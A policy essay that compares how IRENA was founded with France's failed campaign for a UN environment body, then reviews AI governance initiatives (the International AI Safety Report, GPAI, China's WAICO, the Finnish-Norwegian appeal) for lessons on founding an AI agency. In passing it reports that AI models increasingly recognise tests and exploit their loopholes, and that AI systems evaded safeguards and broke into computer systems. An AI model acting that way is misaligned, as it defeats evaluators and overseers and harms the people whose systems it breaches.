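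On 24 October 2008, a little over six months after the first conference, 51 states agreed on the statute in Madrid. The statute gives every member one vote in the assembly, which makes its main decisions by consensus. These decisions pass even if one or two members object, so no single state can block them.

### Seventy-five signatures and a contest for the headquarters

Germany invited every UN member to the signing in Bonn on 26 January 2009. The environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, wanted to finish before the campaign for that September's elections. Sach's team hoped for about 50 signatures. More than 120 governments sent delegations, and 75 signed. The five large countries that had opposed the UN Environment Organization did not sign, and neither did Britain, Canada, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico or South Africa.

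The organisers had left the location of the agency's headquarters open so that countries hoping to host it would join. This worked, but it did not benefit Germany. The United Arab Emirates, an oil exporter, campaigned hard in Africa and the Arab world and offered $136 million over six years, while Germany offered about $11 million. The Abu Dhabi Fund for Development promised a further $50 million a year for renewable projects in developing countries.

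By June 2009 more than 130 states had signed, and that month the signatories chose Abu Dhabi for the headquarters. Germany had not nominated a candidate for director-general because it wanted the headquarters in Bonn. It got neither, though Bonn received a technology centre as consolation.

The statute entered into force on 8 July 2010, after 25 states had ratified it. Around that time, several governments accused the agency's interim head, Hélène Pelosse, of mismanaging its finances and withheld their contributions. Only about $5 million of the $14 million budgeted for 2010 had arrived by June, and the agency froze its spending. Pelosse resigned in October and accused the Emirati government of forcing her out.

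The agency got through this period thanks to Emirati money and a new director-general, Adnan Amin, an experienced Kenyan UN official. Its assembly first met in April 2011. Two years later, voluntary payments from the Emirates and Germany still covered almost 40 per cent of the budget.

### The United States joins and announces its exit

The United States opposed IRENA until Barack Obama became president. A month before the Bonn conference, the US State Department's *The International Renewable Energy Agency* (2008), a cable to all American embassies, told diplomats how to argue against the agency. They were to say that it would duplicate existing work and recommend strengthening bodies such as the IEA. The cable also included a fair question about how IRENA would transfer technology that mostly belonged to private companies.

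Within months, Obama's administration decided to join, and the United States ratified the statute in March 2011. A former deputy head of the IEA told Van de Graaf that joining was "a fairly inexpensive way" for Obama to show that he differed from George W. Bush.

Many of the other latecomers joined because the agency was going ahead anyway and they wanted some influence over it. Britain, Japan and Australia joined along with the United States. According to Roehrkasten and Westphal, the four then tried to limit IRENA's budget and restrict its work to developing countries, partly to protect the IEA. China, which had worried that the agency would set standards and interfere with its energy policy, announced in January 2013 that it would join, and later did. By January 2026 IRENA had 170 member states, plus the EU.

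That month Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). IRENA is on the list of non-UN organisations, as Review Energy's *IRENA regrets U.S. plan to withdraw and warns of impact* reports, though some coverage called it a UN affiliate.

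The United States had failed to pay its 2025 dues of $5 million. IRENA did not expect the 2026 payment either, which left a 22 per cent gap in its operating budget, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Trump dents budget of Abu Dhabi-based renewable energy agency* (2026). The agency stopped hiring senior staff and started looking for private money.

Trump's order did not end American membership by itself, because a member leaves IRENA only at the end of the year in which it notifies the agency. On 11 January IRENA's director-general, Francesco La Camera, said that no formal notice had arrived, according to ANTARA's *US withdrawal won't affect energy transition support in ASEAN*. It is unclear whether the United States has sent one since.

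In September 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States might also leave the IEA unless the agency changed course on climate (Offshore Engineer, *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues*, 2026). American diplomats had recommended the IEA in 2008 as the better home for renewables.

IRENA's achievements are harder to establish than its origins. Van de Graaf thinks it may have pushed the IEA to take renewables more seriously. In September 2008, while governments were still negotiating IRENA's statute, the IEA turned its small renewables unit into a division with nine full-time analysts. He admits he cannot prove the connection. *A place in the sun* (Overland and Reischl, 2018) noted that little systematic research had compared IRENA's standing with the IEA's.

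### France's appeal for a UN Environment Organization

On 2 and 3 February 2007, President Jacques Chirac of France hosted a conference on the environment in Paris. The UN's climate panel had just published its strongest warning yet about global warming. The conference ended with an appeal (unrelated to the November 2026 Paris appeal on AI) in which Chirac and his supporters asked the UN to turn UNEP into "a genuine international organisation to which all countries belong", as AFP's *Chirac Calls For New UN Environment Body* (2007) quotes him.

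Chirac's model was the World Health Organization, a specialized agency in which every member state has a seat. UNEP is only a subsidiary organ of the General Assembly. In 2007 it had a governing council of 58 states and depended mostly on voluntary contributions. Many environmental treaties had separate secretariats and meetings, and supporters of reform hoped a stronger organisation would help coordinate them.

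Forty-six states backed the appeal, though VOA's *46 Countries Back France's Proposal for World Environmental Body* counts 46 besides France. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, they included nearly every European state but only a few developing countries, among them Chile, Ecuador and Cambodia. The United States, Russia, China, India and Brazil opposed the plan. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Andrei Denisov, said that UNEP could already do what was necessary, according to IEMA's *Chirac calls for new UN environment body* (2007).

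The supporters formed a "group of friends of the UNEO" to campaign for the new organisation. According to the communiqué announcing the group, in the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Daily Press Briefing* (2007), it would work within the reform of the UN. So although the friends were a coalition of willing states, they could only ask for the organisation and wait for other members to agree. The campaign lost the leader most closely identified with it when Chirac left office in May 2007, although his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, also supported the idea.

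### From the informal consultations to Rio

UN members had already agreed at their 2005 summit to explore a more coherent institutional framework for environmental work. In 2006 the General Assembly opened informal consultations, chaired by the ambassadors of Mexico and Switzerland. In June 2007 the two ambassadors circulated a paper with a range of options. They had found broad support for improving UNEP but not the agreement needed to create a new organisation.

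The chairs therefore concentrated on smaller improvements, such as better scientific advice and closer coordination between treaties, and circulated a draft resolution in 2008. Governments could not agree on that either. The consultations ended without a result in early 2009, around the time 75 states signed IRENA's statute in Bonn.

Environment ministers then tried to revive the subject through UNEP's council. In 2010 a group of them listed options that still included both a specialized agency and a stronger UNEP. The choice passed to the UN Conference on Sustainable Development, held in Rio de Janeiro in June 2012.

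At Rio, European and African governments wanted the specialized agency, but the United States and several other large countries did not. Delegates were working by consensus, so in the final document, *The Future We Want*, they agreed to strengthen UNEP instead. UNEP would receive more money from the regular UN budget and a stronger role in coordinating environmental work, and every UN member would have a place on its governing council. The General Assembly approved the changes that December and renamed the council the UN Environment Assembly in 2013, but UNEP remained a subsidiary organ.

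This was a defeat for the campaign, but its supporters got part of what they wanted. Chirac had asked for an organisation to which all countries belong, and UNEP's new assembly includes them all. A resolution made this change without governments having to ratify it.

### Why one campaign succeeded

The number of supporters does not explain why Germany's agency was founded and France's was abandoned. France started with 46 states, about as many as Germany hoped to bring to Bonn, and the same five large countries stayed out of both projects at first.

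The campaigns needed very different things from their opponents, however. Germany and its partners needed 25 ratifications, and no outsider could block them. France and its friends wanted to change a body that belonged to all of the UN's then 192 members. If they gave up on consensus and every member voted, they would have needed at least 97 votes, about twice as many as they had. Winning the vote would also have left them with an organisation that some of the world's largest economies did not want to join or fund.

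The 46 states could have founded a world environment organisation by treaty, as Germany did for renewables. But UNEP would have remained alongside it, with its own staff, mandate and links to environmental treaties. The founders would have added another organisation to a field that they complained already had too many.

Germany did not have this problem, because no body with worldwide membership was responsible for renewables. The IEA had done work similar to IRENA's for years, so the United States had a point about duplication. But most developing countries could not join the IEA, so its existence gave them no reason to stay out of IRENA.

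Working outside the UN was not enough on its own to create an agency. Scheer had recommended it since about 2000, with little effect until the German government took up his plan. In 2002, after the Johannesburg summit, Germany and other governments formed a coalition on renewables outside the UN process. Scheer later said this coalition "was not meant to be taken seriously". It had no treaty and did not grow into an agency.

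Money explains IRENA's growth better than its founding. Germany paid for the study, the envoys and much of the preparation, but none of this was expensive. The first 75 states signed before the competition for the headquarters intensified, though some of them hoped for financial help, so the prospect of money probably had an effect from the start. The Emirati campaign then helped bring in about 60 more signatories, and Emirati money kept the agency running in 2010. France had no headquarters to offer, because UNEP was already based in Nairobi.

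Joining IRENA also required little of governments. Members shared a small budget, and the agency could not tell them what to do. Chirac wanted an organisation with more authority, and developing countries had reason to fear that richer ones would use it to restrict their growth. But these greater demands on members can't be the main reason the campaign failed, because by 2008 the UN consultations were about modest improvements that would have required very little of governments, and these failed too.

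This suggests that the need for general agreement is the biggest obstacle. But two cases cannot settle this, because IRENA had almost every advantage at once. Its timing was also lucky, since oil prices were high in 2008, most governments had not yet felt the financial crisis, and Obama took office six days before the signing in Bonn.

### The choice for an AI agency

Glenn's proposal currently looks more like the French campaign. It depends on a General Assembly resolution, and the United States is hostile to any UN role in governing AI. Opponents can also argue that the new scientific panel and the Global Dialogue are enough, as Denisov argued about UNEP. If the Committee of the Willing recommended turning one of those bodies into an agency, it would face nearly all the difficulties France did.

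Willing states could instead follow the German example and design an agency that helps governments test AI models, trains officials and collects reports of accidents. They could found it by a treaty that needs only a few ratifications to take effect. Countries without leading AI companies would have much the same reason to join as many developing countries had in 2008, because they need expertise they don't have at home. A rich state with ambitions in AI might well pay to host the headquarters, as the Emirates did.

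Such an agency would be useful, but it would not do what the Council of Presidents' panel on AGI wanted. A country benefits from wind farms or mine clearance whatever its neighbours do, but making its own AI safe does not protect it from a system that a company elsewhere fails to control. Germany won support for IRENA partly by promising that the agency would never regulate its members, whereas an agency for AGI would have to place some obligations on the states with the leading developers.

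Unlike the IAEA, which gained stronger powers after 1968, IRENA has not grown in the way supporters of a modest agency might hope. Fifteen years after its first assembly, it still gives advice to those who ask for it, and there is little sign that its members want anything more.

American opposition to IRENA lasted only until the next president, and by then the agency already existed for the United States to join. But the next change of policy can just as easily take the United States out again. The founders of an AI agency should therefore plan a budget that could survive losing its largest contributor, which in IRENA's case meant more than a fifth of its operating money.

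## AI studies and organisations already set up by groups of states

Groups of states have already produced an international study of AI and founded two AI organisations without waiting for the other UN members. About 30 governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report in November 2023. Canada and France initiated the Global Partnership on AI, which launched in 2020 with 15 members and merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024. In July 2026, 29 states signed a China-sponsored treaty to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

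Groups of states have therefore found it fairly easy to start work on AI without a consensus, but much harder to keep the United States involved. It joined the Partnership late, withdrew its support from the Safety Report in 2026 and did not sign the WAICO treaty. None of these three initiatives had the job of finding out whether an agency for advanced AI could work, which is what Glenn wants the Committee of the Willing to do.

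### Bletchley Park and the rules for the Safety Report

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and placed the secretariat in its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the participating countries agreed that Britain would provide the secretariat until they found a suitable long-term home for it.

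The General Assembly had no part in this. The sponsors convened themselves, but the UN nominates one person to the Expert Advisory Panel, as do the European Union, the OECD and each participating state.

The rules date from February 2024 and appear in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The advisory panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and secretariat seek agreement among its members, but if they fail, the chair decides. Panel members who still disagree can have their views recorded in a footnote or appendix.

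Under these rules, Bengio does not need governments to approve the text, so no government can hold it up. The UK government said that one of its models was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN-backed body that reviews climate research, but governments approve the summary of each major IPCC report line by line.

Governments can support the report without accepting anything in it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government that backs the report has therefore done little more than nominate an expert and agree to be listed.

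Specialists from outside the team first review early drafts on their subjects. The writers then combine the chapters and send them to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers have to consider the comments but can reject them.

The rules also forbid policy recommendations, so the writers can describe how well a safety measure works but cannot recommend that governments require it. This probably made it easier for China and the United States to join the same study, since neither had to worry that the writers would recommend rules it opposed.

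### The editions and the missing American name

Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, in time for the AI summit in Seoul. The rules called for a fuller version by the end of that year, but it came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The team published two short updates in October and November 2025 and the second full report on 3 February 2026, before a summit in Delhi.

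The United States was among the 30 states that backed the first full report. The UK government's July 2025 list, *International AI Safety Report*, still includes an American nominee to the advisory panel, a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. Australia and the Philippines had not yet named anyone. The second edition lists 29 states, all of the original 30 except the United States. China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia stayed. Russia is on neither edition's list.

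Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back the second edition. The government had commented on earlier drafts, so it withdrew very late in the process. The Commerce Department did not respond to questions about the reasons. The United States had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement a few weeks earlier, so the decision may have had little to do with the text.

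The second edition still drew on American expertise after losing the American government's support. Its writers and advisers include researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it. This is encouraging for the Committee of the Willing, which would probably also have to work without the American government. But companies risk little by commenting on a review of published research. They might be less helpful to a study that could lead to an agency with powers over them, especially if their own government opposed it.

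### Speed, evidence and influence

The interim report took about six months and the first full report about fifteen, which is fast for an international study. This was partly because the rules did not require anyone to negotiate the wording with 30 governments. It also helped that Britain had already agreed to pay for the secretariat and that most of the writers were academics or worked at research institutes.

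A yearly report struggles to keep up with AI. Bengio justified the first update, nine months after the full report, by pointing to how quickly capabilities had changed, according to AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. A study of an agency would go out of date more slowly, because the cost of an inspectorate or the number of ratifications a treaty needs will not change with each new model, although what inspectors can check might.

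The Safety Report is produced quickly, but its access to evidence is limited. Its writers review existing research and have no right to see companies' internal tests. They can cite work that has not yet been peer-reviewed, as they must in such a new field, but they depend on what companies and outside researchers choose to publish. No Chinese company is among the 18 industry reviewers of the second edition, though two of its senior advisers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

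Bengio and colleagues also report that AI models have become better at telling a test from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests, so developers may miss dangerous abilities before they release a model. A group of governments reading the published results would be even less likely to find them. A feasibility study would have to account for this, because an agency that relied on the same tests could give false reassurance.

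The Safety Report's effect on decisions is the hardest to judge. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises an off-the-record discussion among policy experts in July 2026. Participants thought that international forums were converging on which risks matter, and gave some of the credit to the Safety Report and the first report of the UN's scientific panel. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since the participants could not say what governments would have concluded without the reports.

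The two reports are also less independent of each other than they seem. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and he served on the Council of Presidents' panel on AGI. He is among the most qualified people for all three jobs. But governments that distrust his views on AI risk could fairly say they keep hearing from the same person, and a study committee would be more convincing with a different chair.

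The Kenyan newspaper The Standard covered a presentation of the report's second edition at Daystar University in *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*. But no government is known to have adopted or dropped a policy because of it. The report is not allowed to make recommendations, which makes such an effect less likely and harder to trace.

The Safety Report's mandate is therefore only partly suitable for the Committee of the Willing. Governments let a chair decide the report's text because it covers science and commits them to nothing. A feasibility study must cover powers, budgets and treaty terms, on which governments have interests to defend, so they would probably insist on more control and the study would take longer.

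### The Canadian and French plan for a panel on AI

The Safety Report does much of what Canada and France wanted from an earlier body. In June 2018 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron announced an International Panel on AI. Simonite (2020) reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* that they planned to model it on the IPCC and establish it through the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. The plan was also good domestic politics for Trudeau. Brookings notes that Montréal is a centre of AI research in the politically important province of Quebec.

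By January 2020 the United States was the only G7 member that still did not support the project, which its founders now called the Global Partnership on AI. The White House considered it unnecessary bureaucracy and thought too much caution would slow AI down. Science Business also reports early American fears that the group would hamper development.

The Trump administration changed its mind that May, apparently because officials had concluded that staying away would give China too much influence, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). Michael Kratsios, then the White House's chief technology officer, said the Partnership would help counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties.

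Six years later Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejects any global scheme of control over AI. The two positions can be reconciled, because the Partnership had no power over anyone, was outside the UN, and did not include China. An American administration might accept another group on those terms, but a Committee of the Willing that accepted them would exclude China, which has the second-largest AI industry.

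The other six governments continued with the plan after the United States objected, and the United States joined when they were close to starting. Germany had a similar experience with IRENA.

### Four working groups and no treaty

The Partnership began on 15 June 2020 with the European Union and 14 states: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the UK government's *Joint statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the founding members committed to developing AI in line with human rights and "shared democratic values", as set out in the OECD's recommendation on AI. They said they would work with other interested countries, but the wording made it fairly clear that these would not include China.

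Experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society worked in four groups. CADE's *Global Partnership on AI launched* lists the groups' subjects as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. None of the groups focused mainly on the most advanced systems, which is understandable for 2020.

The founders divided the running of the Partnership between two centres and a secretariat. A centre in Montréal supported the first two groups. Inria, France's national institute for computer science, ran a centre in Paris for the other two, according to FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. The secretariat was at the OECD, also in Paris. Canada, Quebec and France paid for the centres, so the Partnership could begin without first negotiating what each member owed. This also makes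 the Partnership's total cost hard to establish, and no reliable figure has surfaced.

In July 2024, the members of the Global Partnership on AI agreed in New Delhi to merge it with the OECD's work on AI. The combined body kept the Partnership's name and included all OECD members, which brought it to 44 countries.

Duplication is the most likely reason. The OECD had its own network of AI experts, had written the principles the Partnership relied on, and already employed the Partnership's secretariat. Many governments belonged to both bodies and were in effect paying for similar work twice. They had little reason to keep the Partnership separate unless it did something the OECD could not.

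Political attention had also moved elsewhere. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments became much more worried about the most capable models. In 2023, the G7 began a new process on such systems, and Britain organised the Bletchley summit. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a new scientific report, although Canada and France had conceived the Partnership as a scientific panel. Supporters had hoped that Bengio's involvement would give the Partnership credibility, but he now led the new report instead.

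The Partnership was cheap and easy to start because its hosts lent it money and staff, but it was also easy to absorb because it had no treaty or dues of its own. IRENA had both and survived its financial crisis in 2010. A treaty and dues matter less for a Committee of the Willing, which should close once it has delivered its study. If the committee recommends an agency, however, the agency's founders should not expect borrowed offices and donations from one or two governments to last.

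### The treaty signed in Shanghai

WAICO does have a treaty, which China produced within a year of proposing the organisation. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, with that city as the provisional seat. Tanner and colleagues report that President Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at an Asia-Pacific summit later that year. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, 29 states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 at the Chinese government's invitation.

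*World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up*, an article on the car website Supercar Blondie, has the fullest list of the signatories. The list agrees with the shorter ones in official and press reports.

| Region | Founding signatories |
|---|---|
| Africa (10) | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia |
| Asia (12) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan |
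| Europe (3) | Belarus, Russia, Serbia |
| Latin America (4) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela |

According to Fudan University (2026), seven more states signed on 31 July (Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam). That brought the total to 36, less than a fifth of the UN's members. IRENA had about twice as many signatories on its first day, though only after nine months of open preparatory meetings.

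According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), the treaty creates an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The organisation is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in what China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A month earlier, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described it as a platform for countries to work together on innovation and narrow the digital divide.

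Public accounts give few details beyond this. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) and InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a longer Greek report, both cover WAICO's aims. Neither explains how members will vote, what they will pay or how many must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Neither says whether WAICO could set standards for companies or check that members follow them. Chinese officials describe the organisation as established, but a state that signs a treaty of this kind is usually not bound by it until it ratifies.

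These details would determine what sort of organisation WAICO is. If every member has one vote and pays modest dues, WAICO could become similar to IRENA, but for AI. If China pays for nearly everything and appoints the leadership, other members will have much less say, even if the treaty makes them formally equal. There is little evidence so far that WAICO is a new centre of AI governance, though some supporters and critics already describe it as one.

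WAICO is not part of the UN. InfoCom reports that the agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. According to Xinhua, he called the organisation a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi had launched in 2023. His presence was a useful endorsement but gave WAICO no legal status at the UN. WAICO would need a relationship agreement to gain that status, and none has been announced.

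### China's reasons and the response abroad

Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the concerns of developing countries, many of which fear having to buy AI from a few foreign companies on those companies' terms. At the Shanghai conference, he promised that China would provide 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). It is unclear whether WAICO will have any role in providing them.

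Xi also called for keeping AI under human control. InfoCom reports that he opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI, and links this remark to American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. An organisation whose members want access to technology gives China allies in that dispute. Magliveras also sees the powers competing for influence, with each wanting to set the norms for AI.

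China's offer still has value for developing countries despite these motives, because it includes what many governments had asked for. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

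The ten African founders are evidence that the offer worked. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who was also in Shanghai, thought WAICO could become a leading institution for AI, according to Xinhua. Chinese state media reported much other praise from foreign guests, but they were unlikely to report complaints.

But many developing countries did not sign. India, Egypt, Nigeria and Mexico are missing from both July lists, as are Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and large ambitions in AI. Official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), so many of the countries that did not sign probably attended and decided to wait.

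No G7 or EU country signed either. Western governments have said little in public about WAICO, and most of the explicit criticism comes from analysts. Tanner and colleagues think China wants to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. In 2020 Kratsios objected that China uses technology in ways that threaten civil liberties, and his objection would also apply to an organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Western governments have reason to be cautious, since several of the founding governments censor and monitor their citizens. But by staying out, Western governments make it more likely that those founders will shape WAICO's work.

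The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It began in December 2025 and had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. Kazakhstan joined at the summit and signed the WAICO treaty three weeks later. Smaller states evidently don't feel they have to choose between the two groups, at least while neither asks much of them.

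WAICO also weakens an objection China might raise against the Committee of the Willing. China's ambassador told the Security Council that AI governance should rest on consensus and criticised exclusive cliques. Yet China had just founded an AI organisation with 28 other states, without a UN mandate or the consent of the remaining states. Chinese diplomats can answer that WAICO is open to everyone, and PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* describes it as open to all sovereign states. The Committee of the Willing should therefore be open to all sovereign states too.

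Which states join an organisation tends to depend on who sponsors it. None of the Partnership's 15 founding members signed the WAICO treaty, and China attracted few governments close to Washington. A Committee of the Willing that Britain or France convened alone would probably start with the opposite imbalance. Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya could help to correct this because, like China, they signed the WAICO treaty and also nominated experts for the 2026 Safety Report. If one of the three co-chaired the committee with a European state, both sides would find it much harder to dismiss the study as the other's project.

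## The two appeals on frontier AI of September and November 2026

Finland and Norway started "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", an appeal for UN members to consider a new institution for frontier AI, and published it on 21 September 2026. The states that joined were mostly European, but they included Kenya, which had signed China's WAICO treaty two months earlier. On 9 November, France presented a second appeal, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed along with several governments.

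The Finnish and Norwegian appeal is the closest governments are known to have come to requesting the study that Glenn wants a Committee of the Willing to do. But its signatories did not assign the work to anyone in particular. By late November, neither appeal was known to have led to a working group, secretariat, budget, deadline or study.

### Three requests from Finland and Norway

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway released their text just before world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. AI systems had recently evaded safeguards and broken into real computer systems, and leading scientists and executives were warning that AI development could move faster than people's ability to manage it.

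The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is short and contains three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
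3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states at capability thresholds.

The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a company can promise to test its own models, but only a government can require other companies to test theirs. The leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring such tests in their own countries.

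The leaders also left open whether the institution they requested should belong to the UN, although they addressed UN members. Their wording would fit an organisation with its own treaty and a relationship agreement with the UN, or one with no formal link to it, like IRENA. Some reports suggest a narrower request, such as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), which describes a possible institution under the UN framework.

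Støre compared the institution to the IAEA in remarks to the Norwegian newspaper VG, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb was less specific, referring in the Finnish launch statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), to international "bodies" that would carry out the same three tasks. He may have been speaking loosely, but the plural would allow states to divide the work among several organisations.

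Støre also went a little further than the text, saying in the launch statement that the most advanced models should develop only at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The leaders did not ask anyone to slow down, as The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted, although the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace that month.

The word "explore" commits a government to very little, which probably helped Finland and Norway collect signatures. A leader who signs can still reject the institution later, as can a state that joins a feasibility study. The signatories have therefore already accepted most of the political commitment the Committee of the Willing would require, though they have not agreed to provide money or people.

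### Meetings at capability thresholds

The institution would convene governments when an AI model reached a level of ability they had agreed on in advance, such as being able to carry out a long cyberattack without human help. This task is less common for an international agency than setting standards or checking compliance, though the IAEA's duty to notify the Security Council is similar.

The leaders set no thresholds and did not describe what governments would do once they met. The text would not oblige a company to stop training a model or delay its release. A duty to meet would still have some value, because governments have not agreed on a level of AI ability at which they must talk. They can already request a Security Council meeting, as France did in September, but each new model can restart the argument about whether the situation is serious enough.

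The harder problem is finding out that a model has reached a threshold. Its developer will usually know first. If companies test their own models and choose what to disclose, they also in effect choose when governments meet. The institution would therefore depend on the other two requests, because it would need prompt incident reports and independent evaluators with real access. Even that might not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues found in the International AI Safety Report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

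"Enable verification" does not specify who would do the checking. The institution could employ its own inspectors, or it could approve methods and let national AI institutes apply them. Inspectors would cost far more and need legal access to companies in the United States and China. National institutes already exist in several countries, but governments that distrust each other might not accept each other's results. A feasibility study would have to compare the two options, and the choice would largely determine the institution's budget.

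### Twenty states and the European Commission

Twenty-two people signed the first version, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported 21 countries plus the Commission, probably because she counted Finland twice. Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers.

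| Region | First signatories |
|---|---|
| Europe (11) | Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Norway, Spain |
| Asia and the Middle East (5) | Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Africa (2) | Kenya, South Africa |
| North America and Oceania (2) | Canada, Australia |

The signatories were geographically diverse for an appeal that two Nordic leaders organised, but no Latin American government signed at the start. Singapore was the only signatory from the eastern half of Asia. The Straits Times called it the only Asian country, overlooking Kazakhstan and the Gulf states. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absent. Russia had not signed either, so the appeal began without any permanent member of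 the Security Council.

The signatories have useful experience. Canada, Ireland, Norway and South Africa helped lead the bans on landmines or cluster munitions, and Germany and the United Arab Emirates paid for much of IRENA's early work. The Netherlands has leverage over the supply of advanced chips. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa had also signed the WAICO treaty, which makes it harder for China to dismiss the appeal as purely Western.

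More governments joined during the autumn. Shortly before a UN summit on 23 November, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, put the total at 32 states and the Commission, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. He did not name the 12 newcomers, and no full list of the 32 has appeared. The 32 states make up about a sixth of the UN's members, and are fewer than the 46 that supported France's 2007 appeal for a UN Environment Organization.

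### Reactions to the first appeal

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the day it launched and repeated the request to explore an institution. This helped Stubb and Støre, but Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 and cannot bind his successor.

President Donald Trump took the opposite view in his speech to the General Assembly the next day. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) quotes him as rejecting any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser used nearly the same words in the Security Council a day later. The American position was therefore clear within 48 hours, and governments that joined afterwards knew they were supporting something the United States opposed.

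Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore explained why a small state might do so anyway. AI's risks cross borders, he wrote, so effective safeguards require international cooperation. He added that governments still had to find practical ways to bring in more countries.

Canada's response casts further doubt on the value of the signatures. Karadeglija reports that Prime Minister Mark Carney had spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. When journalists asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, pointed to planned domestic rules on chatbots and a $150 million investment in Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. He did not offer to host or organise the work on AI the way Canada had for the mine ban.

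Some critics thought the approach was too slow. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, said that politicians were losing control of the companies, not the technology. He argued that a worldwide agreement would take years, while companies carried on as before. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports that he wanted the European Union and the United States to enforce their existing laws, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

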